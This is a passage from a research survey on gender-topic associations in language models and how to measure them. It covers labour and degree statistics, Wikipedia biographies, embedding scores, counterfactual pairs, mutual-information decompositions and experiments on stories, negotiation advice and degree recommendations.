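Definitions of STEM differ too. NCSES counts psychology and the social sciences as science. In the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026), health degrees fall under a separate heading, "S&E-related", which had about 315,000 bachelor's graduates in 2023. Women earned most of the health degrees, so including them would raise women's share. For employment, the National Girls Collaborative Project's *State of Girls and Women in STEM 2026* (2026) puts women's share of the STEM workforce at 35%, but combining the labour survey's three headings for computing and mathematics, architecture and engineering, and the sciences gives 28%. Whether a model shows too few women "in STEM" could therefore depend on whether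 its outputs are compared with 50%, 35% or 28%.

Women's share of engineering degrees varies widely by branch. Women in Academia Report's *Women Earned One Quarter of All Engineering Degrees Awarded in 2024* (2026) gives it as 50.2% in environmental engineering, 49.9% in biomedical engineering and 18.6% in aerospace engineering. The labour survey cannot confirm this spread among working engineers because it includes too few environmental and biomedical engineers for the Bureau to publish a percentage for either. The published figures range from 10.1% for electrical and electronics engineers to 24.9% for chemical engineers, so anyone relying on them would miss the two most balanced branches.

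The engineering degrees also show that predicting a graduate's subject from their gender is different from predicting their gender from their subject. Biomedical engineering has one of the highest shares of women, and in these records a biomedical graduate is equally likely to be a woman or a man. But slightly more women graduated in mechanical engineering, 6,728 compared with 6,642, because it is a much bigger field. A female engineering graduate is therefore marginally more likely to have studied mechanical than biomedical engineering. A model that relied on a stereotype about which subjects women prefer could easily get this wrong, even though the high share of women in biomedical engineering appears to support the stereotype.

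These gaps have been fairly persistent. Over the past fifty years, women have overtaken men in completing bachelor's degrees. The American Institute for Boys and Men found that mostly male fields have become somewhat less male, but mostly female ones have all become more female. The rise in women's education thus brought some subjects closer to balance and moved others further from it. If a model's training text spans several decades, it will reflect different stages of this change.

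### Biographies on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is useful for studying both whom writers cover and what they say about those people, because it has many biographies in a similar format. It is also directly relevant to language models, since developers have long used it as training data.

In *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015) compared six language editions of Wikipedia with outside lists of notable people. Women on those lists were no less likely than men to have an article, but family and romantic relationships were much more prominent in the articles about women. In the English edition, a biography that mentioned a divorce was 4.4 times as likely to be about a woman as about a man. The lists are not a neutral standard, because their compilers may have overlooked notable women, and the comparison cannot reveal such omissions.

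The placement of an event can also differ between women's and men's biographies. Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, used a program to identify events in the career and personal-life sections of celebrities' Wikipedia biographies, then compared how often each event occurred for women and for men. Personal events such as weddings appeared more often in the career sections of women's articles than in those of men's. In one of their examples, the 1930 marriage of the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers was described under "Career" in her article and under "Personal life" in his.

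This example is unusually easy to interpret because both articles describe the same event. Most comparisons are harder. If men's biographies mention football more often, that may be because more of them are about footballers, and biographies of male and female footballers may not differ in this respect. Similarly, a higher rate of family words in women's biographies could partly reflect the professions that made the women famous.

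In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2022) matched each biography of someone in a group with the most similar biography they could find of someone outside it, based on characteristics such as occupation and nationality. They found the matches using the categories that Wikipedia editors attach to each article. The groups included women, transgender people and non-binary people, as well as several ethnic groups in the United States. Some of the differences found without matching came from other characteristics, while others appeared only after matching.

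Matching women and men with similar careers is the better way to test whether Wikipedia's editors write about them differently, but it deliberately removes the career differences between the women and men who have articles. A language model learns from the unmatched text, which contains both kinds of difference, so a raw comparison may be more relevant for predicting the model's associations.

### How much there is to write about

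There can also be less text about women. For *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, Fan and Gardent (2022) built a program that searches the web for a person's name and occupation, selects the most relevant sentences and uses them to write a biography section by section. Editors who try to add women to Wikipedia had named a lack of online evidence as a major obstacle, so Fan and Gardent assembled 1,527 existing biographies of women to test the program.

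In the Wikipedia biographies of women, an average of 24.9% of the words also appeared in the web pages found for that person, compared with 39.8% for a general sample of biographies. The women's biographies were also shorter, averaging 766 words compared with 892.

The program wrote worse biographies of women. Fan and Gardent scored each biography by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real article, with higher scores for closer matches. The general sample scored 21.8, while the four groups of women scored between 17.3 (women in Africa) and 19.7 (women in science). Further training on biographies with similarly poor evidence raised the scores for women in Asia and Africa by only about half a point.

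The comparison doesn't isolate gender. The general sample was not a set of men matched to the women by occupation or country, and more than half of the women were scientists. The women's articles also came from editors' lists and needed one of Wikipedia's two top quality ratings. These differences may explain some of the 15-point gap in overlap. The low scores for women in Africa suggest geography matters as well as gender.

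Still, a gender-topic association could plausibly enter generated text when a program has few facts about a person, because the program may fill the gaps with what is typical of similar people. Human raters found that 68% of the information in the sections written by Fan and Gardent's program was missing from the real article, and they could confirm only 17% of these additions from the web pages. The raters did not compare women with men, so it is still unknown whether the unsupported additions were more stereotyped for women.

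### Word associations over a century

A broader link between text and employment comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that WEAT compares. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared embeddings from different decades with American census data. For each occupation word w, they calculated

score(w) = ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖,

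where m is the average embedding of male words such as "he" and "him", f is the average for female words, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two embeddings. A positive score means that the occupation is closer to the female words.

In embeddings made from recent news articles, the scores followed women's actual shares of the occupations. The shares accounted for about half of the variation in the scores, and occupations near an even split tended to have scores near zero. In the historical embeddings, the average score moved towards the female words between 1910 and 1990, as women's average share of the occupations rose.

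Stereotypes may account for some of the other half of the variation. Garg and colleagues also had ratings of how strongly people stereotyped each occupation as male or female. Where these stereotypes were stronger than the employment figures warranted, the embeddings tended to lean the same way. The associations in text therefore reflect both who does which job and some of the exaggeration in people's beliefs, and a single score doesn't show how much of each it contains.

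The scores have two other limits. They are relative distances, not percentages, so a score for "engineer" does not correspond to a particular number of women in the text. The occupations were also single words such as "nurse" and "engineer". The scores can match well for an occupation and still be far off for its specialties, where the official records show some of the widest differences.

### From records to expectations for a model

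Who does a job, who appears in writing about it and what the writing says about them are three separate distributions. The first two have a simple relationship. For any job,

odds of a woman in the text = odds of a woman in the job × (rate at which women are written about / rate at which men are written about).

Women are 7% of active orthopaedic surgeons, so the odds that a surgeon in the specialty is a woman are 7 to 93, or about 0.075. If journalists profiled each woman three times as often as each man, perhaps because she was unusual, the odds in the profiles would be about 0.23, and women would be the subjects of 18% of them, even if every profile were accurate. Thaler and colleagues found that OLMo's training text was instead more male than the workforce.

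The third distribution can vary while the other two stay fixed. Writers could profile women and men in exact proportion to their numbers and still mention children mainly in the profiles of women. A model trained on those profiles could then produce the right share of female surgeons but write different stories about them than about male surgeons. Researchers can therefore use labour statistics to check the gender a model assigns to a job, which is what the experiments that state a topic test, but not to check most of what the model writes about the person.

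Many subjects have no official records. No agency counts how often real daughters and sons have adventures, make friends or show courage, so a real-world target for bedtime stories would have to come from other stories, with whatever associations those contain. Existing records also leave people out. The AAMC's figures, for example, classify every physician as male or female, so they provide no baseline for non-binary doctors.

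Even a good record doesn't determine what a model should produce. A user who asks for a realistic novel set in an American orthopaedic department in 2025 may want about 7% of the senior surgeons to be women. For a story about trainees, 24% would be more realistic. A teacher who wants a careers leaflet to appeal equally to girls and boys may prefer an even split. A hospital should not use any of these percentages to judge an individual applicant.

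## Formal analysis: associations with no counterpart and associations that vary by subtopic

Removing gender associations from topics requires a target, and neither parity nor real-world shares suits every case. Strict parity would require a model to write about pregnancy as often for men as for women. A model can also meet either target for a topic as a whole while being far from it in the subtopics.

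### The possible targets

Parity requires P(topic | woman) = P(topic | man) for every topic. Its main advantage is that nobody has to decide which differences are acceptable, and anyone can check it by changing the gender cue and comparing the outputs. It works best where everyone has an equal claim to what is being offered. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, give the example of places at public secondary schools, which authorities often allocate by lottery. Career suggestions for schoolchildren are arguably similar.

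The main objection is that parity counts every difference as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models made the same assumption. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which required models to distinguish between groups. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which had nearly perfect scores on two of the older benchmarks, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias usually made models worse at recognising differences. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. The models date from 2024, and the scores don't measure the treatment of gender alone because many of the questions concerned race or religion.

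A real-world target suits requests for an accurate picture of the world as it is. However, the records partly reflect past discrimination, and a model that reproduces them may help preserve its effects. Wang and colleagues therefore separate descriptive questions, about what is true, from normative ones, about what should happen. Some prompts, such as "The woman worked as", can be read either way. More than half of the benchmarks they reviewed relied on such prompts, and most requests for stories are ambiguous in the same way.

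Another possible target is equal treatment unless gender is relevant. A model would ignore gender when a user wants help with a spreadsheet, but not when the user asks which cancer screening to book. This is close to what most people would expect of a human adviser. But someone has to decide when gender is relevant, and models often get this wrong.

Wang and colleagues used two scores to measure this ability. Difference awareness is the share of questions where the group matters on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is

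correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated alike).

A model that always picked the right group when group differences mattered, but also picked a group in all the remaining questions, would score 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness and lowered contextual awareness.

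Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise relevant differences but default to treating groups equally when they have to judge relevance and answer in one step. They had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether the groups called for different treatment and then answer. This gave the highest difference awareness of five prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer, and sometimes made it worse, so misjudging relevance is only part of the problem.

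A narrower target is to remove only the harmful differences. This changes the model least, since most associations may be harmless. In the study by Le Jeune and colleagues, raters judged only about 15% of the associations harmful. The objection is that people disagree about harm, and that individually harmless differences can add up. A story about a girl baking a cake hurts nobody, but a child who hears only such stories may draw conclusions from them.

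Finally, a developer could keep the differences that users want, such as heroines in stories for women who prefer them. This respects users' tastes, but a gender cue is weak evidence of what an individual wants. Users also rarely see what the model would have written for someone else. For open prompts, Wang and colleagues favour letting the user choose. Google Translate, for example, offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify the person's gender. A bedtime story has far more than two possible subjects, so a chatbot would probably have to suggest a few or ask the user.

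These targets conflict less than they seem to, because one of them is often the obvious choice for a given request. The main dispute is over the default for open requests, where the user mentions a gender but doesn't indicate whether it should matter.

### Associations with no counterpart

The simplest test for a gender-topic association is a counterfactual pair, two texts or prompts that differ only in the gender cue. The test assumes that the swapped version is equivalent to the original. The two versions are not equivalent when the association is asymmetric, for at least four reasons.

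Pregnancy and prostate cancer are the clearest cases of associations with no counterpart. Some trans men become pregnant and some trans women get prostate cancer, so the links to gender are not absolute, but no realistic collection of stories would give women and men equal shares of these topics. Suppose pregnancy is the topic of 5% of a model's stories about women and none of its stories about men, and the mix of other topics is the same for both. With equal numbers of stories about women and men, the mutual information between gender and topic is 0.025 bits, more than the 0.02 bits in the earlier invented table, where family and sport each differed by ten percentage points. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the model with the pregnancy stories had the bigger problem.

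If an analyst put pregnancy and prostate cancer into one topic, "reproductive health", their gender associations might balance, even though the two are hardly equivalent. Pregnancy is often a happy event, while prostate cancer is a disease, mostly of later life.

Writers often treat men as the default and mention a surgeon's gender only when she is a woman. In ordinary text, the counterpart of "a female surgeon" is then "a surgeon", and "a male surgeon" suggests that his gender is relevant. A program that counts explicit phrases like these will miss most of the men. The default can also affect topics, because a profile of a female surgeon may discuss being a woman in surgery where a profile of a man would discuss surgery itself. To look for this default in a model, researchers can add a third prompt, with no gender cue, alongside the male and female ones. If its outputs resemble those for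 men much more than those for women, men are the model's default.

Swapping the gender in a text can change how offensive it is. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, illustrates word swapping with the sentence "Who would read a book by a woman", which repeats an old prejudice against female writers. The version about men has no comparable prejudice behind it. Some gendered words also have no equivalent for the other gender. One online comment in Lohia's paper is from a parent who could find no fun, non-derogatory version of "tomboy" for a son, only words like "sissy".

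If a program changes Marie Curie into a man, the text becomes false. Swapping gender can also make statements about laws false, since the American military draft has applied to men and not to women. In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) ruled out any swap that contradicted common knowledge or changed the meaning of the passage. They took their passages mainly from fiction, which mentions fewer real people, and had annotators check the rest. This makes the pairs cleaner, but a test built on fiction can't show how a model handles real people.

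### Excluding asymmetric pairs

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs of sentences that should not necessarily get the same result. They studied programs that estimate how likely an online comment is to be toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Their original classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They wanted these two scores to match, but not the scores for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because only the first is a common insult.

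Their fairness condition was

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in Φ(x),

where f(x) is the predicted probability that comment x is toxic, Φ(x) is the set of its swapped versions, and ε is the largest gap allowed. The remedy for asymmetric counterfactuals is to leave them out of Φ(x), so that the condition does not apply to them.

Comments whose correct label changes when the named group is swapped are hard to find. Garg and colleagues reasoned that such comments would be rarer among non-toxic ones, because a harmless comment usually stays harmless after a swap, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it names. They therefore trained one version of the classifier with a penalty for unequal predictions on non-toxic comments only.

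The exclusion did not work as intended. The penalty never covered toxic comments, but the average gap between their original and swapped versions still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. With the penalty on all comments, it fell to 0.010. The training had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity words almost alike, so it could no longer tell the groups apart even where it should have. A model might likewise become vaguer about pregnancy even if its developer exempts the topic from debiasing.

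Treating the groups alike also caused errors. A version of the classifier with a strong penalty on all comments missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals, compared with none of the 20 comments that only the new version got right.

The rule also missed some asymmetric pairs. Changing "black power" to "white power" can make a harmless comment toxic, but the rule would still have required equal predictions. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) proposed a more general filter, which keeps a swapped sentence x′ only if it is at least as probable as the original x, or P(x) ≤ P(x′). Its successor, *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021), used the language model GPT-2 to calculate the probabilities. A sentence about terrorism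 that names Muslims would typically become less probable if it named another group, so the filter would drop the pair.

This is reasonable for detecting hate speech, but it would be a poor way to choose pairs for removing gendered topics. If a model has learned to associate kitchens with women, "she cleaned the kitchen" will be more probable than "he cleaned the kitchen", and the filter will exempt the stereotyped sentence. The filter would exempt more such sentences as the stereotype got stronger. It would still keep the pair when the original sentence was about a man, but such sentences are rarer.

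Even a perfect filter would not determine how common an exempt topic should be. Suppose 5% of a model's stories about women are about pregnancy and 19% are about engineering, while 20% of its stories about men are about engineering and none are about pregnancy. Once the pregnancy stories are excluded, engineering makes up 20% of the stories about each gender, so the model passes. Now suppose pregnancy rises to 40% of the stories about women and engineering falls to 12%. Engineering still makes up 20% of the remaining stories, so the model still passes, although women now appear in engineering stories much less often than men do. An exempt topic therefore needs a limit on its share, which must be based on one of the other targets.

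### Dependence within a topic

Opposite associations in the subtopics of one subject can cancel out, as they did for rooms in the home. Mutual information makes it possible to calculate how much dependence the broader topic hides. Let G be gender, T the topic and S the subtopic, with each subtopic belonging to exactly one topic. Let H(G) be the uncertainty about gender in bits, and H(G | S) the uncertainty that remains once the subtopic is known. Then

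I(G; S) = H(G) − H(G | S)
= [H(G) − H(G | T)] + [H(G | T) − H(G | S)].

The second line adds and subtracts H(G | T). Its first bracket is I(G; T), the dependence between gender and topic. Anyone who knows the subtopic also knows the topic, so H(G | S) is the same as H(G | S, T), and the second bracket is the dependence between gender and subtopic within topics. This gives

I(G; S) = I(G; T) + I(G; S | T).

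The last term is an average over the topics, weighted by how common each one is:

I(G; S | T) = Σₜ P(t) I(G; S | T = t).

Suppose a model writes 2,000 stories about doctors, half of them about paediatricians and half about surgeons. Women are the main characters in 80% of the paediatrics stories and 20% of the surgery stories. Overall, 1,000 stories are about women and 1,000 about men, so medicine looks perfectly balanced. Within each subtopic, however, the uncertainty about gender is

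−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits,

compared with 1 bit for an even split. The difference, about 0.28 bits, is the dependence within medicine. Someone who guessed the character's gender from the topic would be right half the time, and someone who used the subtopic would be right 80% of the time. If medicine made up only a tenth of the model's output, it would add just 0.028 bits to the total, so a severe split in a rare topic is easy to overlook.

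Neither term can be negative, so removing all dependence at the level of subtopics also removes it at the level of topics. Dependence among subtopics can remain after it is removed at the level of topics. Parity at the finer level is not always desirable. Under a real-world target, some dependence within medicine should remain, because women's recorded shares differ so much between specialties.

Sociologists use the same formula to study segregation, with neighbourhoods or occupations in place of subtopics. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte, 2025) illustrates it with four imaginary cities in two districts. Replacing the cities with their districts loses 22.7% of the information about who lives where, and the southern district accounts for 20.9 of those percentage points. A researcher could likewise find which topics contain the most hidden dependence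 and divide only those more finely.

Mutual information can also change when the gender mix of every subtopic stays the same. *A Method for Studying Differences in Segregation Across Time and Space* (Elbers, 2021) gives an example with three occupations in which a balanced one shrinks and a mostly female one doubles in size. Mutual information changes even though the shares of women and men in each occupation do not. If a debiased model wrote less about nursing and car repair, its score could improve without any change in the gender mix of its nurses or mechanics. Elbers splits the change into a part due to the sizes of the groups and occupations and a part due to the association itself.

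### Simpson's paradox and conditional parity

In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The best-known case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a paper on European discrimination law, includes figures for six departments, which together admitted 44% of men and 30% of women. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six. About half of the men had applied to the two departments that accepted more than 60% of applicants, compared with 7% of the women.

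The same thing could happen in a model's stories. In this invented example, the model chooses the character's job, and the researcher records whether the story mentions family:

| Job | Share of women's stories | Mention family | Share of men's stories | Mention family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Engineer | 20% | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 34% | 100% | 21% |

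Stories about women mention family more often overall, but within each of the two jobs, stories about men mention it more often. The overall pattern reverses because the model writes most women as teachers, and stories about teachers mention family more often than stories about the other job.

Comparing women and men within each job is a test of conditional parity. In the definition by Ritov and colleagues, an output X meets this standard if

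P(X | woman, Z = z) = P(X | man, Z = z) for every value z,

where Z is whatever the researcher holds fixed, such as the job. Ordinary parity is the version with nothing held fixed. Ritov and colleagues point out that neither implies the other. Equal admission rates in every department can still produce unequal rates overall, and equal overall rates can hide opposite gaps in the departments.

Xie and colleagues found signs of such hidden gaps in programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. Suppose a program gets the male versions of one passage right and the female versions wrong, and does the reverse for another passage. Its accuracy is 50% for both genders, although gender affected every answer. The researchers therefore checked whether the answer changed within each set of matched passages, and subtracted the changes that occurred when they swapped two names of the same gender.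 For one program, based on the language model BERT-large, overall accuracy differed by only half a percentage point between genders, which could have been chance, but the matched comparison showed a clear effect of gender.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

In the invented example, both comparisons are arithmetically correct, and which one matters depends on whether the user or the model chose the job. If the user asked for a story about a teacher, the fair comparison is between female and male teachers. If the model chose the job after seeing the gender cue, that choice is part of its response to gender, and holding the job fixed hides most of the effect. Similarly, comparing Berkeley applicants within departments shows whether admissions staff treated women and men differently, but not whether it was fair that the departments women preferred had so few places.

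Holding a variable fixed therefore means accepting any difference that comes from it. This is a value judgement, and it can be abused. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of fairness definitions, warns that a decision maker could game the test by choosing which attributes count as "legitimate", and recommends leaving that choice to legal or subject experts. For example, a company could defend almost any gap in its model's career advice by holding fixed the hobbies users mentioned, even if those hobbies were strongly gendered.

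In the extreme case, the variable held fixed reveals gender completely, and every model passes the test. Ritov and colleagues make this point about car insurers that set prices by postcode, which in segregated areas is a good proxy for race. The equivalent for a language model would be to hold the user's first name fixed. There would be almost no men and women with the same name to compare, so nearly any model would pass.

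*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* recommends reporting the size of the conditional gap and letting courts decide which factors to hold fixed and how large a gap is acceptable. Courts don't make these decisions for bedtime stories, so researchers should at least state their own decisions before they see the results, and report the overall gap alongside the conditional one.

### How fine the subtopics should be

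Dividing a broad topic into subtopics may reveal associations that the overall figures hide, but each division leaves fewer outputs per estimate. If 2,000 stories fall evenly into 100 subtopics, each has 20, and the 95% margin of error for the share of women is about 22 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 385 stories per subtopic, or 38,500 in total. Testing all 100 subtopics at the usual 5% level would also produce about five false positives even if gender had no influence.

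Readers of sparse data can mistake chance for a real difference, or the reverse. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* attributes the admissions gap in Berkeley's department A, where few women applied, to chance. But the department admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male applicants, a difference of about four standard errors. Chance is a much better explanation in department B, which had only 25 female applicants and a gap of eight percentage points.

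Combining the subtopics into one number helps, but the two obvious methods have opposite weaknesses. Averaging the gaps, counted as positive when they lean toward women and negative when they lean toward men, lets real differences cancel out. Mutual information avoids this problem, but like total variation, it rises by chance when there are many subtopics.

It is therefore better to divide a topic where there is already evidence to expect a split, such as the employment records for medicine, and to collect enough outputs for those subtopics. Researchers can always generate more text, but the easiest way to get 400 stories about orthopaedic surgeons is to ask for them, which tests only which gender the model gives the surgeons. Testing how often the model makes a woman a surgeon takes far more stories, because it has to write about surgeons without being asked to.

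## Experiments that state a gender and observe the topics

To test whether a gender cue changes a model's topics, researchers send the same request many times and change only the cue. They have done this with requests for stories, dialogues, career advice and university recommendations. Most of the differences in topic are familiar ones, with more about family and care for women and more about power and money for men. The size of the differences depends heavily on the model, the request and what the researchers count.

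### Stories and dialogues

Lucy and Bamman (2021) ran an early experiment with GPT-3 in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*. They picked ten sentences about each of 2,154 characters from 402 works of contemporary English fiction. Each sentence named the character but contained no "he" or "she". GPT-3 continued each sentence five times, producing about 108,000 stories. For comparison, the researchers also collected the passages that followed the same sentences in the books.

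They inferred each main character's gender mostly from the pronouns GPT-3 used, then fitted an LDA topic model with 50 topics. Stories about women scored higher on family and appearance, and stories about men scored higher on politics, war and machines. Family's share was 1.4 percentage points higher for women, and politics' share was 0.8 points higher for men. These gaps are large relative to the average topic share, which is only 2% with 50 topics. The gender gaps in the generated stories had a correlation of 0.84 with those in the books, so GPT-3 was largely reproducing a feature of published fiction.

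Some of the gap may come from gendered words alone. Lucy and Bamman removed the characters' names before fitting the topic model, but the most probable words in the family topic still included "sister", "girl" and "mom", and the top word in the war topic was "men".

The opening sentences could also have caused the gap, since novelists may put women and men in different situations. GPT-3 sometimes gave the same character different genders in different stories. After "Douloti understood some and didn't understand some", for example, one story continued with "he" and another with "she". In 7,334 such paired stories, the gap fell to 0.7 points for family and 0.3 for politics, but its direction stayed the same. This comparison does not prove that gender changed the topic, because GPT-3 generated the pronouns along with the rest of the story, and a story that had already turned to war may have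 made "he" more likely.

Fixing the topic in the prompt did not remove the gender difference. GPT-3 kept to the topic of the opening sentence more when the topic was family and the main character was a woman, or when the topic was politics and the character was a man. Lucy and Bamman also found that openings that gave the character a powerful action did little to make the later descriptions more powerful. Women with these openings were still described as less powerful than men in general.

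The topic can also depend on who is talking to whom. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, asked GPT-4 for two-line dialogues in six languages, with 100 for each combination of speakers. They used OpenAI's models to sort the dialogues into seven topics. These are some of the English results:

| Topic | Woman to woman | Woman to man | Man to woman | Man to man |
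|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and personal development | 43% | 7% | 11% | 58% |
| Complaints and conflicts | 0% | 39% | 7% | 6% |
| Affection and goodwill | 0% | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Family and housework | 2% | 20% | 2% | 4% |

Two men discussed careers more often than two women did, but whether the speakers had the same gender made a far larger difference. An experiment that varied only one speaker's gender could easily miss this. Appearance was the topic of 8% or 9% of dialogues between women in English, French and Spanish, but of 41% to 51% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In all six languages, the topic was rare or absent when a man took part.

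### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Muthukumarana and colleagues studied bedtime stories written by 16 models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemma. In each prompt, a narrator asked for a story of 100 to 200 words for a daughter or a son, and named the country the family came from. With 12 narrators, 35 countries and five stories per combination, the design called for 67,200 stories. Removing refusals and failed outputs left 62,873.

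Their main measures were counts of agency words, which concern initiative and determination, and communion words, which concern kindness and cooperation. They also counted words for several narrower traits and for family and career. The percentages below adjust for the model, narrator and country:

| Words about | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
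| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The counts imply an average story of roughly 190 words. At that length, a son's story had about half an agency word more than a daughter's and slightly over half a communion word less. These differences are too small to notice in a single story, but across the models as a group, their direction was the same for all 35 countries and all 12 narrators. Sons' stories had about 18% fewer sociability words than daughters' stories when the narrator was a man, and 11% fewer when the narrator was a woman.

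The career result is much weaker than its percentage makes it appear, because it is based on only 320 matches for the eight-word career list, roughly 100 in stories for daughters and 220 in stories for sons. GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemma 3 had no matches, so the study provides little evidence about the jobs that models give to characters.

Muthukumarana and colleagues compared models by the ratio of agency words to communion words, which was 16% higher overall for sons. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 49%, while Mistral 7B's was under 3% and may have been zero. Models with similar overall gaps could differ in which words produced them. GPT-4.1 used agency words about equally often for both children but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used communion words equally often for both but more agency words for sons, so closing the gap would require different changes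 in the two models.

The human ratings support the communion result better than the agency result. Their correlation with the word counts was 0.67 for communion but 0.25 for agency, where the margin of error included zero. The extra agency words in the stories for sons may therefore not make them seem more assertive to a reader. All three reviewers were Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, and parents elsewhere might notice different things.

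These are mostly differences in emphasis rather than topic. Two stories about a lost dragon can contain different numbers of agency words. The counts also covered every character in a story, and the hero's gender may differ from that of the child who hears it.

### Advice on negotiating a job offer

Career advice can vary more in topic, because a person can negotiate about many things besides salary. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent language models 86,000 queries about job offers. They kept the candidate's qualifications, occupation and circumstances the same and changed only the gender cue.

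The first 6,000 queries were open requests for advice, modelled on what professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during university courses. Each stated the candidate's gender, age and occupation. The models recommended salaries $2,408 higher for men on average, and higher for men in every combination of age and occupation.

The other 80,000 queries signalled gender only through names and pronouns. Born and colleagues split them equally among Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap averaged $5,820, but it was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude. The models also recommended wider negotiating ranges for men. Claude's range spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

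In the open requests, the advice mentioned many standard terms, such as health insurance and pensions, about equally often for women and men. The less standard terms were strongly gendered. Women received 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave, while men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of company shares.

The standard terms are near parity partly because the measure counts mentions. If every reply mentions health insurance, women and men must each receive half of the mentions, even if the replies present it as vital to one gender and as an afterthought to the other. The later queries are more informative because they required the models to rank a fixed list of 25 terms, which could reveal a difference in priority even for terms that would appear in every reply.

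The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. An odds ratio above 1 means a higher ranking for women. The largest ratios were 2.32 for remote or hybrid work and 2.26 for parental leave, and the smallest were 0.61 for company shares and 0.63 for help with relocation. Salary increases also ranked higher for men, with an odds ratio of 0.75.

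But a ranking has a fixed number of places, so moving remote work and parental leave up the women's list pushes other terms down. Some of the 14 terms that ranked higher for men may have done so only for this reason. With 80,000 queries, even small differences are statistically significant, and Born and colleagues describe many of the individual effects as modest.

To test whether the rankings followed traditional roles, they asked 500 American adults to rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). They compared these ratings with each term's priority for men minus its priority for women. The rank correlation was −0.71, meaning that terms people associated with caregiving tended to have a lower priority for men relative to women. The margin of error, from −0.86 to −0.45, is wide because there were only 25 terms, but even a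 correlation of −0.45 would be a clear relationship. The relationship held for all four models.

One objection is that the models may be predicting what people want. If women value flexible work more on average, ranking it higher for them might help them. Born and colleagues reply that the candidates had expressed no preferences, and that applying a group average to an individual is discrimination even when the average is accurate. They also cite research in which the gap in preferences shrank once people saw the long-term cost to their pay.

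The objection has some force for terms such as parental leave, which many users might be glad to hear about. But it can't explain the salary gap, since few people would prefer to ask for less money. For the other terms, a model could ask what matters to the user.

### Degree recommendations

When a model recommends a degree, the degree is the topic, so researchers don't need a word list to identify it. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT suggested science and technology courses in different proportions to children with typical girls' and boys' names. The tests covered four languages and children aged 10 to 16.

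In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) collected more than 25,000 recommendations for master's programmes from small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, using imaginary students who were male, female or transgender and who varied in nationality and financial background. The models tended to suggest engineering and computer science to men, social sciences and development studies to women, and gender studies and social work to transgender students. Women and transgender students received many suggestions in social policy even after stating that they had a strong engineering background.

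The researchers also ran a version that stated only the student's gender. The most frequently recommended programme differed little between women and men. Mistral's was computer science for both, and Llama's was data science for women and computer science for men. For transgender students, it was social work from Mistral and gender studies from Llama and Gemma. Comparing only women with men would have missed this gap, which was the largest. The most frequent programme is a crude summary, however, because the rest of the list can differ even when the top item is the same.

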